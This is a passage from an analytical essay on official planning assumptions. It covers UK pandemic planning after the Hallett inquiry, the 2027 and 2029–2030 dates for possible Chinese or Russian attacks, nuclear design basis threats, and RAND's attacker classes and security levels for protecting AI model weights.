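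Hallett found that the scientific advisers did little to correct this. They sat on committees that mostly answered the government's questions. Peter Horby, who chaired the committee on new respiratory viruses from 2018, said the health department largely commissioned the content of the committee's meetings. Another member, Wendy Barclay, said such tasks filled the agenda and left no time for the unexpected. The head of the vaccines committee could not recall the department asking it about any pandemic other than influenza.

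The scientists disagreed about whether this was a fault. Jonathan Van-Tam, Horby's predecessor, thought a government committee should keep to its brief and departments should ask better questions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, suggested that advisers spend 80% of their time on questions the government asks and 20% on questions it does not, and Hallett endorsed his suggestion. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, thought an amateur like himself could not have told the experts they were wrong, but could have asked whether they were answering the right questions.

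The summary of Hallett's report says that "groupthink" often undermined the advice, while a later chapter says only that groupthink may have affected it. The evidence from the committees fits the later chapter better, because it shows that the experts had little time to discuss other diseases, not that they had talked one another out of worrying about them.

### What the inquiry wanted and what it got

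Hallett made ten recommendations. She said the government should stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk and assess a range of scenarios, including what it could do to prevent them. It should rewrite its emergency strategy at least every three years, hold a pandemic exercise just as often, and publish the findings within three months. Outside "red teams" should regularly challenge the plans. Hallett also wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each emergency, and to create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

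The government announced a review of national resilience in July 2024, the month the report came out. Two years later the Cabinet Office reported a good deal of progress. The government had run Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and followed it with a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. Pandemic planning now covered all five routes by which diseases spread, instead of concentrating on influenza. A red team had also challenged the government's assessment of its own capabilities.

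However, the government kept the lead departments. The Cabinet Office is responsible for the system and also chooses who sits on the independent panels that scrutinise it. In September 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that the government use several scenarios for a single risk. Officials are still reviewing how to do this, with changes due from 2027.

The public register has changed more in its labels than in its method. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) replaces pandemic influenza with "disease X", an unknown pathogen, but its reasonable worst case still assumes that half the population falls ill, with a warning that the true share could be higher or lower. It puts the chance of such a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%, which is consistent with the old figure of 3% a year (about 14% over five years).

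Another part of government, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), seems to have reached a higher figure. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the agency's 2025 assessment put the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%. UKHSA's *Health security risk assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025) uses the same five-year period and a similar method. The two figures may describe pandemics of different severity, but a hospital manager who reads both will not know which to use for planning.

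### The case for the old list

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team behind the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that planning for everything was impossible. Her team aimed to use a few good scenarios to work out what capabilities the country needed, and then adapt them to whatever happened. It did not have the staff to write several versions of each pandemic scenario. This objection is serious, because three versions of each of the 95 entries in the current register would make 285 scenarios, and departments might then choose the version that suited their budgets, as the American armed services did.

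No list could cover every disease. Scientists think about 750,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could infect people. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses wrote that it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19, and Hallett agreed.

Planning for influenza also produced work that is useful in any severe pandemic. After Cygnus, officials worked on emergency legislation, guidance on which patients to treat first, and plans for handling large numbers of bodies and running essential services with many staff off sick. Whitty thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails, though he accepted that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic.

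This defence rebuts the charge that planners should have predicted Covid-19, but it does not explain the gap between 200 deaths and 820,000. One extra scenario, for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, would have led planners to consider mass testing with little extra work. The government could write extra scenarios for the few emergencies that would disrupt the whole country and leave the rest unchanged.

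### A virus cannot read the plan

Hallett wants the government to take pandemics as seriously as threats from a hostile state. Some of the inquiry's lessons also apply to planning for war. War planners can mistake one scenario for the whole range of dangers, leave out experts' caveats, or assume that nothing they do will affect the outcome. An exercise whose scenario begins after the first attack will not show whether the country could have prevented it.

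But a virus does not choose its target based on the defences. Suppose a government can protect either the northern or the southern half of its power grid, or split the money between them. A coming storm has a 70% chance of hitting the north. The storm would cause 2 billion in damage to a fully protected half, 10 billion to an unprotected half, and 6 billion to either half if the money is split.

| Plan | Expected loss from the storm | Loss from a saboteur who has read the plan |
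|---|---|---|
| Protect the north | 4.4 billion | 10 billion |
| Split the money | 6 billion | 6 billion |

The government should protect the more likely target against the storm but split the money against the saboteur, because protecting the north makes an attack on the south certain. It could also toss a coin to decide which half to protect and keep the result secret, which would bring the expected loss from the saboteur to 6 billion as well.

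Secrecy is therefore more useful against an adversary than against a disease. Hallett's advice to publish the findings of every exercise is sound for pandemics, but a report on which power stations failed a sabotage exercise would help a saboteur. The public register already leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. But councils and companies cannot prepare for what they are not told about, as the Local Government Association found with Exercise Alice.

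Past frequency is a weaker guide to hostile acts than to pandemics. Three pandemics in a century give a rough idea of how often to expect one, because government plans did not affect whether a new virus emerged. An adversary, however, may be more likely to attack a country that looks unprepared, so planning for an attack can change how likely it is.

Assessors score hostile acts only two years ahead, which suits a police force deciding where to post officers next summer. But a transport ministry planning a bridge that takes four years to build has to make assumptions about the years after that.

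## Planning dates for a war with China or Russia, 2020 to 2026

For decades, Australian governments assumed they would get ten years' warning of a major attack. The ten years would begin only when a country in the region started to build the forces for an invasion. Under the Ten Year Rule, by contrast, the British assumed from 1928 that they had ten years of peace from any given day, whatever was happening in the world. Paul Dibb, who reviewed Australia's defences for the government in 1986, thought no neighbour could build an invasion force in under a decade, even with a great deal of outside help. Australia could therefore keep a small "core force" in peacetime and expand it if a neighbour began to arm.

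That assumption worked while no nearby country had the forces to threaten Australia. By 2020 China had the region's largest navy and many long-range missiles, so it could threaten Australia without another ten years of building. If it decided to, Australia might get very little notice. In July 2020 the government's *Defence Strategic Update* dropped the ten-year assumption. Ministers still thought a major war in the region was unlikely, but less so than before. They also worried about cyber-attacks and economic coercion, which had already begun.

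The government promised A$270 billion of military investment over the next decade, but it did not set a new warning time to replace the ten years. In 2023 Angus Houston, a former defence chief, and Stephen Smith, a former defence minister, also concluded in a review that the ten-year warning time had gone. They divided planning into three periods: 2023 to 2025, 2026 to 2030, and 2031 onwards. Australia's most expensive purchase, nuclear-powered submarines, falls in the last period because the first are due from the United States in the early 2030s, and dropping the ten-year assumption did not shorten the time needed to build them.

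### 2027 and Taiwan

The United States acquired a date on 9 March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said the Chinese threat to Taiwan "is manifest during this decade, in fact in the next six years", as quoted by the Global Taiwan Institute (2021). The six years became known as the "Davidson window". He gave no probability and did not say whether he meant that China would be able to invade or would want to. According to the Taipei Times' *China could attack by 2027*, Beijing accused him of hyping the threat to inflate American defence spending.

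William Burns, then director of the CIA, later clarified that China's leader, Xi Jinping, wanted his armed forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. Centrum.cz's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* points out that 2027 was a target for readiness, not an attack date, and that researchers at the US Congress repeatedly explained the difference. An order to be ready shows that Xi wants the option of invading, but his forces might miss the deadline, and he might not use them if they met it.

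Official statements have mostly distinguished China's ability to invade Taiwan from its intent to do so. In late 2025 the Pentagon said China aimed to be capable of winning a war over Taiwan by 2027, when its army turns 100, and was refining ways to take the island by "brute force". In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". Army Times (2026) reported both statements, which are compatible. The agencies also found that China had no fixed timeline for unification, and that its officials knew an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agencies' assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's remarks. Bryce Barros, a defence analyst interviewed in TaiwanPlus' *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan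 in 2027*, was not surprised by the finding and thought people had confused capability with intent.

The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that by October 2026 American officials had become more doubtful about an early invasion of Taiwan and thought one unlikely before 2028. One reason was that anti-corruption purges had left only two working members on the seven-member commission that runs China's armed forces, and had slowed purchases of advanced weapons, according to Centrum.cz. The other was that Beijing was waiting for Taiwan's presidential election in 2028, and might consider force if the pro-independence party won again.

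The election is a more useful signpost than the centenary because it is connected to a reason for attacking. Britain's Falklands assessment of July 1981 included a very similar condition, but nobody updated the assessment when Argentina began to lose hope of a peaceful transfer.

The US Army in the Pacific has nevertheless kept 2027 as its planning date. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that its commander, General Ronald Clark, was asked on 27 October whether the Davidson window was still relevant, and said yes. Clark had been Davidson's chief of staff and helped prepare the 2021 testimony. He described 2027 as a deadline for preparedness, not a forecast, and his command has been moving troops, equipment and supplies forward to meet it.

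This is a fair way to use a planning assumption. The purges might delay China by one year or five, and supplies in place by 2027 will still be there in 2029. A commander who moved the deadline with every new estimate would find it hard to finish anything. But the main reason for choosing 2027 was China's own deadline, which it now seems likely to miss, so the Army will need a better reason to spend much more on meeting the date.

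Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has also adopted 2027 as the target year for a high state of combat readiness. Some of the weapons will arrive later. The island's stock of anti-ship missiles, for example, is not due to pass 1,800 until early 2029.

### 2029, 2030 and Russia

The dates for Russia began as estimates of how long the country would take to rebuild its army, which was fighting in Ukraine. In April 2024 General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, said that by 2029 Russia could have rebuilt its forces enough to attack NATO. Simon Saradzhyan collected this and two dozen similar statements in the Belfer Center's *Would Russia Attack NATO and, If So, When?*, published in June 2025. The forecasters most often named 2030 (13 times), 2029 (12) and 2028 (10) as the year when Russia would be *able* to attack, and 2027 and 2028 (five times each) as the year when it might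 *intend* to.

The forecasters probably had different wars in mind. Otherwise, their counts taken together would mean that Russia was likely to want a war before it could fight one. Danish military intelligence distinguished three possible wars, and counted the time to each from the end or freezing of the war in Ukraine.

| Type of war | Time after the fighting in Ukraine stops | If it had stopped at the end of 2025 |
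|---|---|---|
| Against one neighbouring country | 6 months | Mid-2026 |
| Regional, around the Baltic Sea | 2 years | End of 2027 |
| Large-scale, if the United States stays out | 5 years | End of 2030 |

Quoted alone, the last row gives the impression that NATO is safe until 2030, and the first makes the danger seem immediate.

Public statements now mostly omit the condition about Ukraine. In September 2023 the outgoing head of Estonia's military intelligence said Russia would need three to five years to recover if the war stopped that day. The war was still going on in June 2026, so by his reasoning the date should have moved to between 2029 and 2031 at the earliest. Breuer's date was still 2029. NATO's top commander reported in 2025 that Russia was rebuilding faster than most analysts had expected, and that its army was larger than before the war. The date may therefore be right, but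 for a different reason from the original one.

Some of the estimates also moved forward with the calendar, as the Ten Year Rule had after 1928. In early 2024 Germany's defence minister put the danger five to eight years away, which meant 2029 to 2032. The German estimate was still five to eight years in May 2025, which moved the dates to 2030 to 2033. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in June 2025 that Russia could be ready "within five years", or by 2030. If officials had repeated his phrase every summer, that date would have slipped by a year each time. Most of them have instead named a year, which at least lets people see how much time is left.

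### From "could be able" to "the deadline"

While the year stayed roughly the same, the claims about it became stronger.

| Speaker | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| General Breuer | April 2024 | By 2029 an attack on NATO "could be possible" |
| General Thierry Burkhard, French defence chief | July 2025 | In five years Russia could again "pose a military threat to NATO" |
| General Breuer | May 2026 | Various indicators point to "one possible date of a Russian attack on NATO: 2029" |
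| Keir Starmer, British prime minister | June 2026 | "there could be an attack by Russia on NATO as soon as 2030" |
| A speaker in the House of Commons | July 2026 | "The deadline is not contested" |

Burkhard's remark appeared in UNITED24 Media under a headline that Russia could strike NATO by 2030. Breuer's second statement comes from European Pravda's *Germany says Russia could be ready to attack NATO by 2029* (2026), and he added that an attack could happen earlier. He was speaking to a German newspaper, so translation may explain some of the change. Blackburn (2026) reported Starmer's statement, which the prime minister described as the intelligence assessment of Britain and other NATO countries. The last speaker, in Westminster Brief's *Rearmament and Warfighting Readiness*, quoted Starmer but treated the year as settled.

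Starmer's wording was still cautious, but he did not say how likely an attack was. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that Russia will have the necessary forces by 2030, and a 4% chance that it would use them that year if it had them. The chance of such an attack in 2030 is then 2%. The sentence "There could be an attack as soon as 2030" would be true whether the chance was 2% or 40%.

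The same vagueness makes it easy for allies to agree. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, said all 32 NATO members agreed that Russia "might have the capability" to invade one of them in 2029. He called this "NATO-agreed intelligence" (The Kyiv Independent, *'It’s NATO-agreed intelligence'*). A government that put the chance at 15% and one that put it at 70% could both have accepted "might", as Kent's colleagues accepted "serious possibility".

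*How Nato is preparing for European conflict with Russia in 2030* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute RUSI, gives a different account. It reports that there was no consensus on how long Russia would need to rebuild, because that depended on what Russia wanted to do, so NATO's leaders tried to pick a realistic target for improving their own defences. If this is correct, the date partly reflects how fast NATO can rearm, and evidence about Russia alone cannot show whether the date is right.

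Dates used in military exercises can also be mistaken for forecasts. In May 2026 NATO troops in London practised the defence of Estonia against a Russian invasion set in 2030. The invasion was only a scenario, but the Polish website Forsal described it as "forecast" for that year.

### What MPs heard in November 2026

In late October 2026 Britain's new defence secretary, Wes Streeting, wrote that by 2030 Russia's forces and war economy "could put them in a position to attack", and that this left Britain "a little over 1,000 days" to be ready to fight and win. Eastern Eye reported that he thought Russia had already been willing to do harm, but that its capacity to do so had changed.

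The following month the House of Commons Defence Committee questioned Jeremy Pocklington, the Ministry of Defence's most senior civil servant. London Loves Business reported the exchange. Emma Lewell, a Labour MP, said people widely believed that Russia could attack NATO by 2030, and that Streeting had gone further by indicating July 2029. Pocklington replied that the ministry was not predicting an attack in 2030 and that the date was "a planning assumption to increase our readiness".

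Lewell's date of July 2029 seems to come from rounding. About 1,160 days remained between late October 2026 and the start of 2030, but a thousand days would end in late July 2029. The difference could affect orders for weapons with long delivery times. If shells took 36 months to deliver and were ordered on the day Streeting's article appeared, they would arrive in October 2029, before 2030 but three months after Lewell's date.

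Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether most of the defence budget would produce equipment only after 2030. Air Marshal Tim Jones, who is responsible for developing the future force, said 2030 was "not a destination", because if the ministry planned for war in 2030, the war would come in 2031. Martin said it could also come in 2029. Jones agreed, and said every armed force had to balance being ready now against modernising.

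Martin had good reason to ask his question. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) repeats NATO's warning that Russia could be ready to use force by the end of the decade, and allocates £298 billion over the four years to March 2030. But the National Audit Office found that most of the spending linked to the 2025 Strategic Defence Review would come after 2029–30, according to London Loves Business' *Defence chiefs face growing funding black hole*. Defence spending was due to reach 2.68% of national income by 2030. John Healey had asked for 3%, and resigned as defence secretary in June over the difference.

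In 2010 the British government planned to have its forces reorganised for wars after 2020, and in 2015, after Russia had seized Crimea, it moved the target to 2025. Dorman's *The New 'Ten Year Rule' and the Defence 'Commentariat'* compared this to the early 1930s, when ministers stopped assuming peace but delayed paying for rearmament. The 2015 review stressed that the threats were urgent, but the brigades and aircraft carriers it proposed would not be ready for a decade.

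Britain could still be ready by 2030 even if much of the spending comes late. New frigates are expensive and slow to build, but spare parts, maintenance and ammunition can make existing ships usable much sooner. London Loves Business' *Burnham warned 'Britain is at risk'* reports that Ed Arnold of RUSI told the committee that readiness was mostly about fleet availability and that cash could improve it. The number of ships able to sail is therefore a better test of the 2030 assumption than the share of the budget spent by then. Britain does badly on this test too. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence in the High North* (2026) found shortages of anti-submarine frigates and amphibious ships, and poor availability of destroyers and submarines.

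Some British decisions seem to depend on the 2030 date. The investment plan includes £11.1 billion for weapons and munitions, and at least six new explosives factories by 2030. But Luke Pollard, the minister for readiness, told MPs in November that the ministry did not rely on a single fixed three-year readiness plan for each service, so it is unclear whether the army, navy and air force are all preparing for the same year.

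Officials also described the date in different ways. In June they called it an intelligence assessment, and in November a planning assumption. On 1 December Streeting told an investment conference that NATO had asked Britain to be ready by 2030, because a conflict was becoming more plausible. If Russia's army collapsed next year, the ministry would need to know which kind of date it had, because a request from allies, unlike an assessment, might stand until they agreed to change it.

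### Sweden plans for three months

Sweden's planning assumptions cover the whole state. The country ran down its civil defence after the Cold War, but in 2015 the government ordered agencies to start planning for war again. This planning is part of "total defence", which includes the armed forces and civil bodies such as hospitals, power companies and local councils. In June 2016 the armed forces and the civil contingencies agency issued a joint basis for planning, so that military and civil planners would work from the same picture of the threat and know what to expect of each other.

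Sweden's defence resolution, which parliament passed in 2020, requires society to be able to cope with at least three months of serious disruption, with war on Swedish territory for part of that time. The authorities also ask households to be prepared to manage on their own for a week.

A common duration coordinates stocks in the way a common date coordinates orders. A hospital whose generators burn 1,000 litres of diesel a day needs 90,000 litres to last three months. If it stores that much but the water company stores only two weeks of chemicals, the hospital will have power but no clean water from the third week. If both plan for the same duration, each can see what it lacks. The duration also stays useful if the forecast of war changes, because three months of diesel is the same amount in 2028 and 2032. But somebody still has to set a timetable for when the hospital must have the diesel.

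The effect of these assumptions is hard to measure. Agencies resumed planning, and Sweden held a national total defence exercise from 2019 to 2021, its first in decades. But Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Sweden joined NATO in 2024 and spent much more on defence. Swedish agencies would probably have prepared for war after the invasion whatever the joint document contained. The document's main benefit may have been that agencies had already been discussing how to prepare for six years.

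### Do the dates help?

Supporters of a public date think it makes people act. Streeting told the same conference that the arms industry was too slow and too small to absorb a sudden doubling of NATO's defence budgets, which is a good reason to give companies a target year. In Germany, Antena 3 reports, Freuding cited the urgency of 2029 to argue against relying only on weapons that would take years to develop, and called for "interim solutions" to fill the gaps. Tan Dhesi, who chairs the British committee, said that if ministers were serious about their 2030 date, work on Britain's weaknesses had to start as soon as possible.

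The planning date has had less effect on the British budget. Ministers, MPs and the opposition all accepted 2030, but the government's investment plan still chose not to raise defence spending to 3% of national income by then. London Loves Business' *Britain’s defence delusion* reports that the ministry signed more than 400 contracts worth over £4 billion in the four months after the plan appeared, though it is impossible to say how many it would have signed without a date.

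Critics worry that people come to treat planning dates as predictions. Engelsberg Ideas' *How Russia sees the next war* counts more than 35 official Western declarations that envisage a Russian attack on NATO, and describes the result as a "known future" in which the only question is when the attack will come. Saradzhyan thinks the repeated warnings are clearly meant to win public support for higher spending. The number of declarations is weak evidence of danger because many of the speakers share intelligence and quote one another.

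Officials have not agreed that war is likely. Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of Britain's armed forces, said in 2025 that Russia would not attack NATO. In November 2026 a British intelligence chief told a seminar in Cambridge that Russia was not actively seeking war with the alliance and that his greatest fear was a serious miscalculation. Știrile ProTV's *Şeful serviciilor de informaţii britanice, avertisment despre Rusia* reports that he also denied that the 2030 date was a prediction. Canadian analysts had reached almost the same conclusion about the Soviet Union in 1953. Graham, in *Right-Sizing the Russian Threat*, thinks severe constraints on Moscow make an attack unlikely in the near future, and wants Europe to combine deterrence with diplomacy.

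Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he was convinced Russia would not attack NATO, and Rutte has said he sees no immediate threat to its territory. *NATO will Großbritannien bis 2030 kampfbereit sehen*, published by the partisan German-language website Unser Mitteleuropa, collects these statements along with Russia's denials. Vladimir Putin said the same month that Russia had neither plans nor a motive to attack. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, warned that European talk of preparing for war could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

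The denials deserve little weight, because Russia would make them whether or not it planned an attack. Days before Russia invaded Ukraine, its defence minister reportedly denied any plan to do so. Lavrov's warning is harder to dismiss, because it could be true even though he has an obvious interest in making it. Streeting believes the opposite, that the better Britain prepares, the less likely it is to need to fight.

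Even a small change in the chance of war, in either direction, would matter a great deal. The bridge in the invented country costs 1 billion and saves 20 billion if there is a war, so at a 10% chance of war it is worth 1 billion more than it costs. Suppose the war would cost another 500 billion even with the bridge. The gain would disappear if building the bridge raised the chance of war to 10.2%, and double if it lowered the chance to 9.8%. No intelligence agency can measure a change of 0.2 percentage points, so governments have to judge how their preparations look from Moscow. What they build probably matters, because air defences and fuel stores are less alarming to a neighbour than missiles that can reach its capital.

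A date can also make the years before it seem safe. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged in June 2025 that Russia could act against a NATO country before 2030 without first rebuilding its army to its earlier size, according to Euromaidan Press' *Five-year window*. A year later, Nordic intelligence chiefs and senior officers told The Kyiv Independent's sources at several public broadcasters that the danger was greatest in the next one to three years, while Europe was still rearming. As with the "year of maximum danger" in the 1950s, one group expects the danger to begin at about the time another expects it to ease. If the Nordic officials are right, weapons that arrive in 2029 may be too late, and Europe should first repair the ships and vehicles it already has.

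## Common definitions of the attacker: nuclear sites and AI developers

Ministries use a planning date to know when to be ready, but the guards at a nuclear power station also need to know what kind of attack to prepare for. Nuclear regulators therefore set a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attacker that a protected site must be able to defend against. It covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, and any help they might have from an employee. It is a planning assumption, not a forecast of an attack. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), American officials said they knew of no specific plan to attack a nuclear power station.

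In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses nuclear power stations, relies on other agencies for intelligence about terrorist groups. Its threat assessment staff decide which of the groups' capabilities a power station might face. They consider, for example, whether terrorists have used a weapon in stable countries or only in civil wars, and whether they have used it against a well-guarded target. The commissioners who head the NRC then vote on the staff's recommendations. Power companies have to write a security plan, hire guards and undergo mock attacks.

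The description is deliberately weaker than the worst possible attack. Since 1967 an American rule has excused power companies from defending against an "enemy of the United States". According to NRC officials, the rule was meant to cover a possible Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida. The federal government is mainly responsible for stopping stronger attacks, including attacks from the air, but companies must take steps to limit the damage.

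With a common definition of the attacker, companies know which defenses to pay for and the government knows which attacks it must handle itself, as long as both agree on where the companies' responsibility ends. Suppose analysts rank possible attacks from 1 to 10 by strength, and the regulator tells private guards to prepare for anything up to 6. If the police and the army have planned only for attacks of 9 and above, nobody is preparing for 7 or 8. If the regulator then lowers the guards' limit to 5 to save money, nobody is preparing for 6 either, and the police may never hear about the change.

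### The revision after September 2001

The NRC issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 2001, it approved a version with more attackers, more weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The staff set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They decided against a higher number because the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger group before it attacked.

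The NRC had sent a draft to the industry and other authorities that January. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the power companies, objected to the size of the bomb, several weapons, and the assumption that an employee might violently join the attack. It estimated that guarding against such an employee would cost $5 million a year per site in extra staff, or $325 million across the country's 65 sites. It also pointed out that some sites had too little land to keep such a large bomb at a safe distance.

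The staff reduced the bomb in the definition to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons, but kept the possibility of a violent employee. The commissioners removed two more weapons and let companies reduce the risk from employees through background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

GAO thought the process was generally logical. Its main objection was that the staff who assessed the threat also collected the industry's comments, and made changes the industry had asked for even though the intelligence had not changed. This made it look as if the threat description depended on what companies thought they could afford. GAO accepted that commissioners could consider what private guards can reasonably do, but found that they had no agreed criteria for doing so. Individual commissioners gave different reasons for dropping the two weapons, and the memorandum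 recording the decision included none.

The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. To save time after September 2001, it had consulted the industry while still assessing the threat, but it had since gone back to drafting its proposals first. It denied that its decisions were arbitrary, saying that the voting records explained them, and argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgement too much. GAO later recorded that the NRC had nevertheless given other branches the job of collecting feedback.

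The auditors did not prove that the industry had dictated the changes, since staff can review the same intelligence and reach a different view. But the Department of Energy, which has its own sites with radioactive material, used similar intelligence and included weapons that the NRC had dropped. This suggests that the NRC was allowing for what private guards could do. That is reasonable, but it is a separate judgement from how strong the attackers might be, and readers need to see both. NATO's 2030 date may have the same problem if it partly reflects how fast the allies can rearm.

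One commissioner suggested keeping a larger bomb in the description and exempting sites with too little land. Officials could then have seen which sites were exposed and arranged other protection for them.

In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to revise the description through a public process and to consider 12 factors, including attackers with expert knowledge of a site and attacks on shipments of spent fuel (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The proposed rules added a vehicle bomb coordinated with a second assault, and the final rules were due in May 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

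A site that prepares for the official attacker may still be unprepared for a different one. The mock attackers also had to stay within the official description, so a site that passed showed only that it could stop the expected attack. By November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites. It had also just approved harder exercises, but only for sites that volunteered after doing well in the standard ones. The commissioners assumed that an attack might come without specific warning, which was more cautious than what Israel's army assumed in 1973.

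### RAND's five classes of attacker

AI developers have to protect their models' *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine what a model can do. Training a leading model is very expensive, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's safeguards.

The closest thing to a design basis threat for AI is in RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes. The table summarises the definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints.

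| Class | Typical attacker | Comparable team | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 capable person | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, in a standard operation | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
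| 5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Class 3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have little money but already have access.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, so a company at level 3 should usually be able to stop class 3 attackers. To decide which defences belong at each level, the researchers listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class, and a defence generally went into the lowest level at which the attack it guards against became feasible. In an example from a RAND press release (2024), an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance.

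Each score applies to a single operation. RAND estimates that the top states can each carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If ten of these operations targeted one company and each had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would succeed.

Level 1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Level 3 adds a programme against insider threats. At level 5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 9% at level 3, 0.8% at level 4 and less than 0.01% at level 5. These figures assume that the layers are independent. An employee with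 the keys to several of them could make eight layers no better than two.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed most about the top two, which cover the most dangerous attackers and are therefore less certain. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined leading state.

### Who had adopted the scale by late 2026

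RAND intended its levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime, but the AI industry has begun to use them as a common scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to them when it sets security levels for models with dangerous abilities, but it adopts only RAND's security goals and not the specific measures. Two companies could therefore both report "level 2" and mean different things, as Kent's colleagues did when they used "serious possibility".

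The same framework recommends level 4 for models that can automate a certain amount of AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and a hostile state has a 50% chance of stealing each one. The state then has a 97% chance of getting at least one. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the state's chance drops only to 94%. If all five do so, it drops to 23%. A developer that acts alone pays the full cost of the heavy spending and slows its own research, while the public gains very little.

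In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It lists security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The task force began with the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings and chips with new security features, because nobody can add these at short notice. The transport ministry in the earlier example had to start its bridge early for the same reason.

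RAND has also made its own levels more practical. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns level 3 into 262 specific controls that a company could introduce in six to 12 months. In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now build level 5 data centres with proven technology, but only for running finished models. Their limited connections and fixed software would make them unsuitable for most customers.

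On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, ratings that Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes to two people familiar with the matter. Being just below a level may be worse than it sounds, because strong defences against hacking do not make up for a weak defence against bribery. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the level required. It also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, as saying that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

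Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of the most powerful models. The government asks developers to submit these models 30 days before release, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework's details. The assessment can help officials prepare for what a new model might do, but a model can pass it and still be easy to steal.

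### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear companies and AI developers both need to know which attackers they are responsible for stopping, and both have to consider threats from their own employees. In both fields, the right level of protection depends on what an attacker could do after succeeding. The Department of Energy requires much stronger defences at sites that store nuclear weapons than at sites where the main danger is a release of radiation, and Google DeepMind bases its security levels on what a model can do.

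The largest difference is in who deals with hostile states. American power companies do not have to defend against them, but they are the most dangerous thieves AI developers face, and developers have no equivalent of the 1967 rule to limit their responsibility. RAND describes the attackers but leaves each company to choose a security level. Companies may be unable to do some of the work without the government. For example, the draft level 5 standard leaves open whether they can vet their employees well enough on their own. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. The NRC's staff already start from such intelligence when they revise the design basis threat.

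A theft of weights is also harder to notice than an assault on a reactor, because the original stays in place. NRC officials pointed out that someone stealing nuclear material has to get out of the site as well as in, which gives the guards a second chance to stop them. AI developers can give themselves a similar chance by limiting how fast data can leave. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed.

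Such a limit would not protect the research methods behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's scale to cover these methods, note that an employee can give away some of the most valuable ones in casual conversation.

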